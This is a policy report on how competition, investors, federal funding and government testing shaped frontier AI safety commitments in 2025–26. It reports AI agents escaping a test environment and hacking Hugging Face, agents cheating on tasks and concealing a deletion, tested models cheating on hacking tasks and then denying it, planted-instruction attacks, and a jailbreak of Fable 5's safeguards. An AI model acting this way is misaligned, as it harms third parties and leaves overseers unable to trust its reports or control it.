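According to the July policy, if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reported that the company cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

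Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that some now consider any developer's safety commitment worthless. The defence is that a company that can see it will not keep a promise should say so in advance, and Anthropic did so openly. It also took on new duties, including publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months and seeking outside review in some circumstances. If it justifies a dangerous model partly by citing the danger of rivals' models, its board and an independent trust must both approve. The policy therefore gives outsiders more to check but sets fewer firm limits on the company, much as California and New York replaced limits on release with disclosure.

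In April 2025, OpenAI changed its *Preparedness Framework* to let the company reduce its safeguards in a given area if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without similar protections. OpenAI must announce any reduction, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. The company reasons that a careless rival raises the risk to the world whatever OpenAI does, so OpenAI's own safeguards prevent less harm.

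The conditions are stricter than a reader might expect from Fortune's (2025) account of the criticism, which centred on OpenAI's statement that "we may adjust our requirements". But two of them are easier to meet when the rival is less careful. A promise to be safer than the least careful developer requires very little if that developer has almost no safeguards, and one more risky model adds less to the overall risk once another is already available. OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the clause, which would require a public announcement.

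Google DeepMind put a similar condition in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It reasoned that some safeguards do society much less good unless all the relevant developers adopt them, and that its own adoption might depend on theirs. Security against theft is a good example, because securing one company's model achieves little if a thief can take an equally capable one from a competitor. The reasoning is weaker for a danger that comes from the company's own model, such as an AI agent that attacks other people's systems, because a safeguard against that prevents harm whatever competitors do.

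### Investors and the duties that remain

In the racing model, each team acts as a single decision-maker, but a company's owners and directors may disagree about how much risk to take. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. From 2019 it raised money through a subsidiary that capped investors' returns at a multiple of what they put in. By 2025 investors wanted the cap removed. SoftBank, the Japanese firm leading a $40 billion investment round, could have cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI also had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities. In May 2025, after talks with them, it gave up a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control.

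OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Microsoft received about 27% of the shares and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, about 26%. Employees and other investors hold the rest, with no limit on what they can earn. The foundation still appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Under the agreements with the two attorneys general, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security questions, and a committee of the foundation's board can stop a release.

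The restructuring formally gave investors a larger reward for growth but no right to put growth ahead of safety. In practice, growth and safety are hard to separate. Almost the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the company when the restructuring took effect, and most of the foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, so the foundation protects the mission but also gains when the company grows. The directors' duty to ignore profit applies only to decisions they recognise as being about safety. They could treat a choice to spend less on computing power for safety research, for instance, as an ordinary budget decision.

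Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect a majority of its directors, and the trust's members have no financial stake in the company. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports.

Both companies plan stock market listings, which would bring in many more shareholders who can sell as soon as growth slows. This would probably increase the pressure to release models quickly, but a listing also brings a legal duty to tell investors about important risks. Delaware law lets shareholders sue a public benefit corporation whose directors ignore its public purpose. The shareholders who sue must normally own at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less. A pension fund that cared about AI safety could easily hold that much, but it would have trouble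 winning because the law gives directors wide discretion in balancing profit against the public purpose.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. Weeks later, OpenAI found that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's framework. A model at that level needs sufficient safeguards even during development.

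OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also isolated its research systems more strictly from the internet and extended its monitoring, which now takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If staff cannot rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity.

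OpenAI's two-week pause in AI training is evidence against the view that competition always overrides safety promises. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the company had never before paused any part of its development for safety reasons. OpenAI paused despite having strong rivals, and no court or regulator forced it to. Still, it had just suffered a public failure, which gave it commercial reasons to be careful, and it continued work on products for customers. OpenAI also said that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack.

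The interruption was also short. On 1 September, less than four weeks after the first warning about Astra, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model was the first to reach the Critical level. The company began releasing it within days. Its framework allows such a release if the safeguards are good enough, but an internal group judges whether they are, and OpenAI's leaders make the final decision.

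OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, does not seem to think voluntary pauses will be enough. He wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "at maximum speed for much longer". *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common and wanted governments and outside auditors to make the companies' frameworks mandatory. He also argued that the need for defensive systems was the best reason to keep building smarter models quickly, which is hard to reconcile with a slowdown.

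OpenAI has asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models during training. The racing model explains why a company might want this, since a leader can take a precaution with less risk of losing its lead when the law stops rivals from skipping it. The change would also make competitors pay for monitoring that OpenAI already does, but the rule seems sensible after the events of July.

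### What outsiders found

Researchers have started to check companies' safety claims. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' wishes. The three reviewers work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Their best guess in October was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training.

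They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This matters because safety that depends on limited capability will shrink as the models improve, and Anthropic has changed its policy, giving up its general promise to stop if its safeguards don't keep pace.

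The review was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. For a second review, in November, Anthropic gave METR far more of its private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for speeding up AI research.

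That disagreement shows that whether a threshold counts as crossed can depend on who interprets it. On 8 July Anthropic had revised its definition of automated AI research. Under the new definition, if AI tools keep progress at its usual pace while other sources of progress run out, the threshold has not been crossed, however much the tools contribute. Anthropic argues that the threshold should detect runaway acceleration, not steady progress. This is reasonable, but the change also makes it harder to trigger the promises that apply to models that cross the threshold, and Anthropic made the change itself. METR could publish its doubts, but it has no power to make Anthropic act on them.

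The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026 to measure how often different companies' AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test uses 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent assigned to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

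| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These companies compete for many of the same customers, yet the highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, so competition leaves developers a good deal of choice. The seven lowest rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that something about those companies matters, perhaps their training methods or the customers they serve. But the rates for Google's two models differ by nearly as much as the highest and lowest in the table, even though the company had the same investors and safety framework for both, so much of the difference must come from decisions about individual models.

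Customers also notice and dislike cheating, so the market rewards a company for reducing it. The market rewards precautions against a rare catastrophe much less, and a low cheating rate is weak evidence of such precautions. OpenAI has the best score in the table, but its agents attacked Hugging Face only months earlier while looking for the answers to a test. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on hacking tasks in July and found that all five cheated. Most denied it when asked.

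### How much of the change competition explains

The case that competition weakened safety promises is strongest for Anthropic, which named competition as a reason and built its new promises around what competitors do. A company's explanation of its own conduct deserves some suspicion, since blaming rivals sounds better than admitting to wanting revenue, but the details fit Anthropic's explanation. It kept its promise to delay if it has a clear lead, when delay would hurt it least, but dropped the promise for situations where a careless rival is close.

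Competition was probably not the only reason Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause. Measuring biological risk is a hard scientific problem, and one company's computers would not be safe from the best state hackers even if its competitors waited. But Anthropic could have dealt with both problems by rewriting its thresholds and security standards while keeping the general promise. Its decision to drop the promise is harder to explain without competition.

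The law may also have contributed. SB 53 has required large developers to follow their published safety plans since January 2026, and Anthropic announced the rewrite of its voluntary framework less than eight weeks later. A company has an obvious reason to promise less once a state can fine it for breaking its promises. But the timing is weak evidence, because Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document. OpenAI published a similar document in May. A company with two documents may be able to change its voluntary framework without breaking the law, as long as it follows the legal one.

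The evidence is thinner for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their clauses show that both companies wanted room to respond to careless rivals, but neither is known to have lowered a safeguard for that reason. No public evidence connects a change in a framework to a demand from investors. OpenAI added its clause six months before the restructuring, so the new ownership cannot have caused it, although the company had agreed to the SoftBank investment only two weeks before adding the clause. Internal records of what each company expected a delay to cost, and who objected to it, would settle much of this. If the companies list their shares, shareholder lawsuits may eventually make some of those records public.

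## What federal money pays for

The federal government provides much of the money for AI researchers' salaries, students and computers at American universities. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports basic research outside medicine, was the largest federal funder of university computer science in fiscal 2024, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). Federal officials therefore help decide which questions about AI researchers outside AI companies can afford to study.

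### How funding steers research

An agency usually publishes a call for proposals first, and researchers shape their plans to fit it. In March 2026 the Energy Department issued a call for the Genesis Mission, the national AI research platform that Trump had ordered the previous November. According to FedScoop, the call offered more than $293 million to interdisciplinary teams that would each work on one of the department's challenges. The department had published 26 of these in February, covering energy, basic science and national security. A chemist who wants to design materials with AI can apply directly, but a computer scientist who studies whether AI agents deceive their users would have to present the work as a contribution to one of the challenges or look for money elsewhere.

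In 2023 the NSF and Open Philanthropy, a private foundation, offered $20 million over two years for research on safe machine-learning systems. The call excluded projects that would make a system safer mainly by making it better at its ordinary tasks. Companies already had commercial reasons to do that work, so the exclusion directed public money to research they were less likely to pay for.

For fiscal 2026, NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* listed "explainability and robustness" among the subjects the agency would support. A year later, NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) listed "interpretability, control and robustness". In between, Trump's AI Action Plan called for research on how models work and how to control them. The change in wording probably helps safety researchers, although NSF didn't set aside a specific sum for these topics.

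Researchers also need computing power, because experiments on a small model may reveal little about a frontier model. NSF's pilot programme, the National AI Research Resource, gives researchers access to computers and data, and NSF plans to make it permanent. Without such help, a university team has to work on smaller models or ask a company for access, which the company can refuse.

The government attaches conditions to its grants, as Trump's December 2025 order tried to do with states' broadband money. Under an August 2025 order, senior political appointees review discretionary research awards, and agencies favour institutions with lower overhead. Supporters can argue that elected leaders should answer for how scientists spend public money. But an appointee may reject a study because its results might embarrass the administration, and researchers who expect that may never propose it.

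In April 2026 Trump also dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board, which sets NSF's policies and approves its largest awards. Every seat was still empty in early July. NSF promises in its *FY 2027 Budget Request* to eliminate "woke and weaponized grant programs", so a researcher who studies racial bias in AI has reason to doubt that an application would succeed.

Funding decisions affect research careers. NSF estimates that under the president's 2027 request it would fund 7% of the proposals it receives, down from 18%. A professor without a grant can hire fewer doctoral students, and a student who can't find a funded place may join a company instead. Cutting research funding for one year can therefore reduce the number of independent experts for many years.

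### What Congress provided and what the president requested

A president's budget request is only a proposal to Congress. For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, Trump requested $4.0 billion for NSF, 55% less than Congress had provided for 2026. Zhang (2026), in *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF*, notes that the request repeated proposals Congress had rejected a year earlier.

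| Recipient | Money provided | President's request for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| NSF, AI research and education | $965 million (2025 plan) | $655 million |
| NIST, the federal standards institute, all AI work | $56 million (2026) | $73 million |
| CAISI (part of the NIST total) | Up to $10 million (2026) | $27–28 million |
| Energy Department, Genesis Mission | $320 million in awards, and $293 million offered in the March call | $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers, and part of a $7.1 billion science budget |
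| Pentagon, AI infrastructure | No comparable figure | $46.0 billion over several years |
| Pentagon, drones and other autonomous systems | $226 million for its autonomy group (2026) | $53.6 billion over five years |

NSF's funding for AI research would fall by about a third from the 2025 plan. The agency's total budget would fall by a larger proportion, so AI's share of it would rise from 11% to 17%.

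The president proposed increasing NIST's AI funding, with almost all of the increase going to CAISI, while cutting NIST's total budget by 54%. For 2026, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI but only "up to" $10 million on CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. The House Science Committee puts CAISI's total under the president's proposal at $27 million, and *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts it at $28 million. The increase would help pay for 34 new positions in NIST's AI work. Not all of it is for safety, since about $5 million would go to publishing evaluations of frontier models and promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values".

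According to IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, most of the money for the Genesis Mission has come from the Energy Department's regular budget and some from the July 2025 tax and spending law, which gave the department $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI. Much of the money is therefore not new. The department's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* makes AI a primary focus of its Office of Science while cutting the office's total budget by $1.1 billion, which would leave less for research that doesn't involve AI.

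The Pentagon's figures are by far the largest and the least certain. In the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), the $46 billion would build computing centres that the government mostly owns, and the $53.6 billion would buy drones, defences against them and the software to run them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon’s $350 Billion Reconciliation Request* reports that the money requested for the Pentagon's autonomy group would cover five years, so the group's annual funding would average about 47 times its 2026 budget. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) compares the full request with that one-year budget of $226 million, which makes the increase look more than 200-fold.

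Congress may never provide most of this money. The administration put it in a $350 billion package that Republicans could pass without Democratic votes. CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* (2026) found that Congress had enacted none of the package by late August, and that the House and Senate budget plans allowed only $60 billion for it. Once the new Congress begins in January, Republicans will no longer be able to pass such a package alone.

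The ordinary spending bills are late too. Trapnell (2026) reported on 30 November, in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, that temporary funding would run out on 11 December and would most likely be extended again, into February or March. Temporary funding generally keeps agencies at the previous year's level, so CAISI will probably have to wait for its increase.

### How much goes to safety research

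No federal budget has a line for AI safety, so any estimate depends on what counts as safety. The estimate below counts research and testing meant to find, understand or control dangerous behaviour in AI systems. The total it uses is $1,341 million, the sum of NSF's AI funding ($965 million), NIST's ($56 million) and the first Genesis awards ($320 million).

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
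| NSF | $10 million, the yearly size of the 2023 safety programme | $97 million, a tenth of its AI funding |
| NIST | $10 million, for CAISI only | $56 million, for all its AI work |
| Genesis Mission | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $20 million | $153 million |
| Share of $1,341 million | 1.5% | 11.4% |

The true share is probably closer to the low estimate. Interpretability, control and robustness together form one of about a dozen topics on NSF's list, and NSF's AI funding also pays for education and computers. Much of NIST's AI work concerns general standards. However, some Genesis projects may produce useful safety research, and the total leaves out military and health agencies that fund such research. The figures also come from different years. The share is probably below 5%, but the data don't support a more precise estimate.

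Including Pentagon spending would make the share much smaller. Adding one year of the requested drone money, about $10.7 billion, would reduce the estimates to between 0.2% and 1.3%. That comparison makes the share look too small, because most of the drone money would buy equipment rather than pay for research.

The UK AI Security Institute, Britain's equivalent of CAISI, has a budget of about £66 million (nearly $90 million) a year, more than eight times CAISI's ceiling for 2026. Even the president's request would give CAISI less than a third of the British sum. The two may differ less in capacity than in budget, because the British institute also funds outside research and CAISI can call on experts elsewhere in the American government.

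Both budgets are far smaller than the companies' budgets. Google's parent, Alphabet, spent about $91 billion on data centres and other capital in 2025, or more than $10 million an hour. Companies don't publish comparable totals for safety, but OpenAI's monitoring of its own research gives some idea of the scale. It uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If that work used $500 million of computing power a year, the monitoring would cost about $100 million, ten times CAISI's entire budget.

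### The government as part-owner

In August 2025 Trump called for Lip-Bu Tan, the chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, to resign over his past investments in China. Two weeks later Intel agreed to sell the government about 10% of its shares for $8.9 billion. The money came from federal support that Intel had won but not yet received, most of it grants to build factories in the United States. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters.

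The administration argues that taxpayers should share in the profits of companies they support. Under President Biden's terms, Intel would have received the same money without giving up any shares. By the end of 2025, Intel's stock was trading far above the $20.47 a share the government had paid. Supporters add that the country needs an American company that can make advanced chips, and that a public stake makes private investors more willing to fund it.

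The stake also gives the government a financial interest in a company it regulates. The Commerce Department, which negotiated the Intel deal, also decides which chips American firms may sell abroad. The government's full holding is about 433 million shares, so it loses about $433 million on paper for each dollar Intel's share price falls. An export rule that hurt Intel would therefore lower the value of the government's investment, while a rule that hurt only Intel's competitors might raise it. Officials don't personally keep the gains, which weakens the incentive to favor Intel, but an administration that has boasted of a good investment will not want to be blamed for a loss.

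More such stakes may follow. The Department of War asked for $1 billion to start an investment fund whose possible targets include AI hardware, and $189 million for a unit to coordinate its economic powers. The department describes one of the unit's functions as "build and own". Like the drone money, these sums are part of the $350 billion package that Congress had not passed by late August.

### A share of chip sales to China

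Governments restrict chip exports partly because training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips. The United States began broadly limiting sales to China in 2022. In April 2025 the Trump administration also blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with those limits. It reversed that decision in July, and in August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling such chips in China.

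The arrangement had two legal problems. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a 2018 law bars the government from charging a fee for an export licence. The arrangement also earned little at first, because Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20.

In December 2025 Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, if the government received 25%. The Commerce Department wrote the change into its rules in January 2026. It now considers applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming it will refuse them. The number of chips sold to China may not exceed half the number sold to American customers, a laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and buyers may not put them to military use. Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips did not qualify. The government collects its 25% as a tariff when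 the chips enter the United States for testing, so it is a tax on imports and avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

If Nvidia sold $10 billion of H200s to China in a year, the government would collect $2.5 billion, more than twice what NSF planned to spend on AI in 2025. An official who refused a licence on security grounds would also give up the revenue from those sales. A flat fee for processing applications would not create this conflict, because the government would receive the same amount whether it approved or refused.

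The administration argues that the sales serve national security because Chinese developers who build on American chips remain dependent on American suppliers, and Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei lose customers and money for research. Critics reply that China will buy the chips only until its own are good enough, and will use them to catch up in the meantime. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, a smaller lead forces the leader to take fewer precautions, so helping a close competitor can reduce safety even if nobody misuses the chips. Who is right depends largely on how soon Chinese factories could supply enough chips without American help, and well-informed people disagree about that.

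There is no proof that the revenue changed the decision. In 2025 the administration also wanted China to keep supplying rare earths, the metals that American manufacturers need for magnets, and Lutnick linked the return of the H20 to talks about that supply. Nvidia also lobbied hard for the sales. The budget request is some evidence that the government wants to do more than sell. MeriTalk reports that the bureau responsible for export controls would receive $215 million on top of its $235 million for 2026, partly to hire agents to investigate the theft of American technology. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers against Anthropic's models, but it had no share of their revenue to lose. A stronger test would be whether the department ever refuses a large H200 order that meets its published conditions.

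### Does public money favour speed and military use?

The president requested $46 billion for military AI infrastructure and less than $30 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Genesis Mission aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade, and the Energy Department chose the mission's challenges to serve that goal.

The claim is weaker as a description of a recent change. Congress also allowed up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute in fiscal 2024, under Biden, so safety testing was already a very small part of federal spending. Trump's budget request would increase its funding. The administration can fairly say that it cut many parts of NIST and protected this one, and that a military facing armed drones can't wait for perfect safety research. Some military spending also improves safety, because commanders need weapons that do what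 they expect.

A larger budget for CAISI would not replace independent university research, because CAISI tests what officials ask it to test, while a professor with a grant can study a danger that officials have overlooked or would rather not discuss. The request would increase CAISI's budget by about $17 million and cut NSF's AI funding by about $310 million from its 2025 plan. If just 6% of the lost NSF money would have gone to safety, safety research would lose more than CAISI gained.

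### Does it matter beside private capital?

Public money has little effect on how fast companies build frontier models. NSF's entire AI budget for 2025 was about 1% of Alphabet's capital spending that year, so doubling or abolishing it would hardly affect any company's next release.

Small sums make much more difference in research that companies have little reason to fund. In 2025 Open Philanthropy became one of the main funders of technical research on AI safety by offering about $40 million, four times CAISI's funding ceiling. A federal programme of the same size would cost about 4% of NSF's 2025 AI funding. It could pay for work that a company might not want published, such as evidence that a popular safeguard fails.

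Private money can't easily replace federal funding for this research, because a company that pays for a study of its own model can usually decide what the researchers see. A foundation is more independent, but it can't compel a company to hand over a model or give its own researchers classified information about weapons. The government can already share classified information with its staff, and a new law could let it compel companies to hand over models. Although the extra $17 million is less than Alphabet spends on capital in two hours, it would more than double the budget of CAISI, the main federal body that tests frontier models.

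## Government testing of new models before release

CAISI, the government's main team for testing frontier models, is part of NIST and began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its mission changed considerably under Trump, but much of its testing continued. In 2026 the administration decided it wanted to examine new models before release. It gave the leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and CAISI stopped publishing its findings.

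### The institute and its agreements

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in early November 2023, days after Biden signed his executive order on AI. NIST sets standards but does not regulate, so the institute could not require companies to submit models or stop a release, and had to persuade them to cooperate. In February 2024 more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations joined a research consortium to support its work, and in August Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let it test their models.

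According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), NIST would receive major new models from both companies "prior to and following their public release". The agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests, and other frontier developers had not signed. The institute did publish some results. In late 2024, it and its British counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and they reported how well each could help with biology, hacking and software development.

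### What changed in the documents

In early March 2025 NIST sent the consortium's members a revised research agreement, which Wired compared with the earlier version. In June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name and a new list of duties.

| | AI Safety Institute, 2023–24 | From 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Advance "the science of AI safety" | Help American companies innovate and keep their commercial systems secure |
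| Risks to study | Risks to national security, public safety and individual rights | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
| Work abroad | Build a network of similar institutes | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments |
| Skills sought from research partners | Included AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness | Dropped all three terms and gave priority to "reducing ideological bias" |
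| AI-made content | Develop tools to label it and trace its origin | No longer mentioned in the research agreement |

Under Biden, the AI Safety Institute counted unfair treatment by biased systems as a safety problem. Its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), no longer has to look for it. Because CAISI is told to focus on "demonstrable" risks, officials can also ignore dangers that nobody has yet shown, such as a model that hides its abilities from testers. CAISI's focus still includes biological and hacking risks, which took up much of the testing in 2024.

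Lutnick complained in June 2025 that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". A year later, he cited national security when he forced two of Anthropic's models off the market.

Voluntary testing continued after the name change. In June 2026 Anthropic described nearly two years of work with US government partners on testing models before deployment, spanning both administrations. CAISI also began publishing studies of Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. The finding was useful to anyone choosing a model, and it also suited an administration that wanted other countries to buy American AI.

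### Why the White House turned to testing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit flaws in major operating systems without human help. It kept the model from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations so that they could fix their software first. When Anthropic proposed adding about 70 more, the White House objected, citing national security and questioning whether the company had enough computing power to serve its existing Mythos users and the government.

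Outside evidence supports much of Anthropic's warning, although the company had a commercial interest in making its model sound powerful and Sacks had accused it of fear-mongering six months before. In June, the research group Epoch AI concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

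Officials moved quickly after the announcement. In late April the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the White House, met technology companies and trade groups to discuss Mythos Preview and similar models. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that officials were considering mandatory Pentagon tests for models that federal, state and local governments use. A day later the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). House members also asked for a federal plan to handle the many software flaws that AI was about to uncover, in a letter of 13 May published by the Office of Representative Latta (2026).

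Mythos Preview was probably the main cause of the change, but not the only one. Washington Technology's *White House cyber shop is crafting AI security policy framework* (2026) reported that the same White House office was already writing an AI security policy in February. That policy was meant to build security into American AI products. Having the government examine models before release was a much bigger step, and officials took it only after seeing what Mythos Preview could do.

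### The order of 2 June, step by step

The order Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up the review.

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". They also set the threshold above which a model needs special attention.
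2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The order does not define the term, because the threshold is part of the classified process.
3. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". Officials must protect the company's secrets.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, such as operators of power grids or banks, that will have the model early and can use it to repair their own systems.
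5. Nothing in this part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The order gives the government at most thirty days to review a model, so a developer could offer two days and still take part. A developer could also refuse altogether, since the order contains no penalty. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if a major company declines, the threshold covers too few models, or the review is too short to find a problem.

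The last step limits only the order's section on frontier models, and a later clause preserves every power agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore still restrict a model through export controls, and did so ten days later.

CAISI does not appear in the order. The Commerce Secretary has a right to be consulted, through the director of NIST, but the NSA sets much of the standard and makes the final decision. The NSA has far more experience of hacking than NIST and can use secret intelligence about what foreign attackers can do. But it has little tradition of publishing its work, and much of that work depends on finding flaws in other people's software.

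### What the order leaves out

The benchmark measures only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify as a covered frontier model unless it was also very good at hacking, although biological risk was on CAISI's list in 2025. The order also does not address discrimination, harm to users' mental health, or models that deceive their developers or resist control. The Congressional Research Service describes a shift from AI safety, which includes making a model's behaviour fit human values, to AI security, which includes protecting systems from attack.

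A review tied to release can also come too late. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before OpenAI had released them. About 700 agents took part, according to an independent investigation cited in Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). Under the order, developers can consult the government about a model still under development, but the government asks for access only before a planned release. OpenAI's proposal that California require monitoring during training would do more to address this danger.

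The narrow scope has some justification. Hacking was the newly urgent danger, and testers can measure it fairly well by giving a model a computer to break into. Nobody has an equally good test for whether a model will behave well when it believes no one is watching. But CAISI and its British counterpart had already tested models for biological risk, so the government could have included those tests from the start.

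### Two restricted releases in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards against misuse. Three days later Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that forbade foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, to use either model without a licence. He feared that Chinese or Russian intelligence services might use the models for cyberattacks, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

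The dispute began after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and the government learned of their report. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of how serious this was. Sacks said that the method made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

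Anthropic later tested that claim and reported the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In one case, Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to produce code that exploited a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tried, including its small and much older Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Anthropic also wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI held that view of the old safeguards, the case for taking the model away from every customer was weak. But Anthropic ran the model comparison itself, and CAISI has published no account of its own, so Anthropic is the only public source for what CAISI concluded.

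The legal basis was also uncertain. The department relied mainly on a 2018 export law and on rules against helping foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power. Rozenshtein still found the legal theory plausible, at least for the model's weights, which are the numbers needed to run a copy. A customer with employees in Canada sued, but the department lifted the controls on 30 June, which probably left a judge little to decide.

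OpenAI faced a milder form of the same pressure. On 26 June, at the government's request, it gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Quartz (2026) reported that there were 20 partners and that, according to a memo from Sam Altman, officials were approving access "customer by customer". In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI objected to making this the normal procedure, arguing that it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July.

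| Model | What the government did | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Export controls from 12 to 30 June | Nobody could use it until 1 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The same controls, eased on 26 June | Selected US organisations regained access first |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked for a limited preview | About 20 partners had it for 13 days before everyone else |
| Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber | Received early access in July | No known delay |

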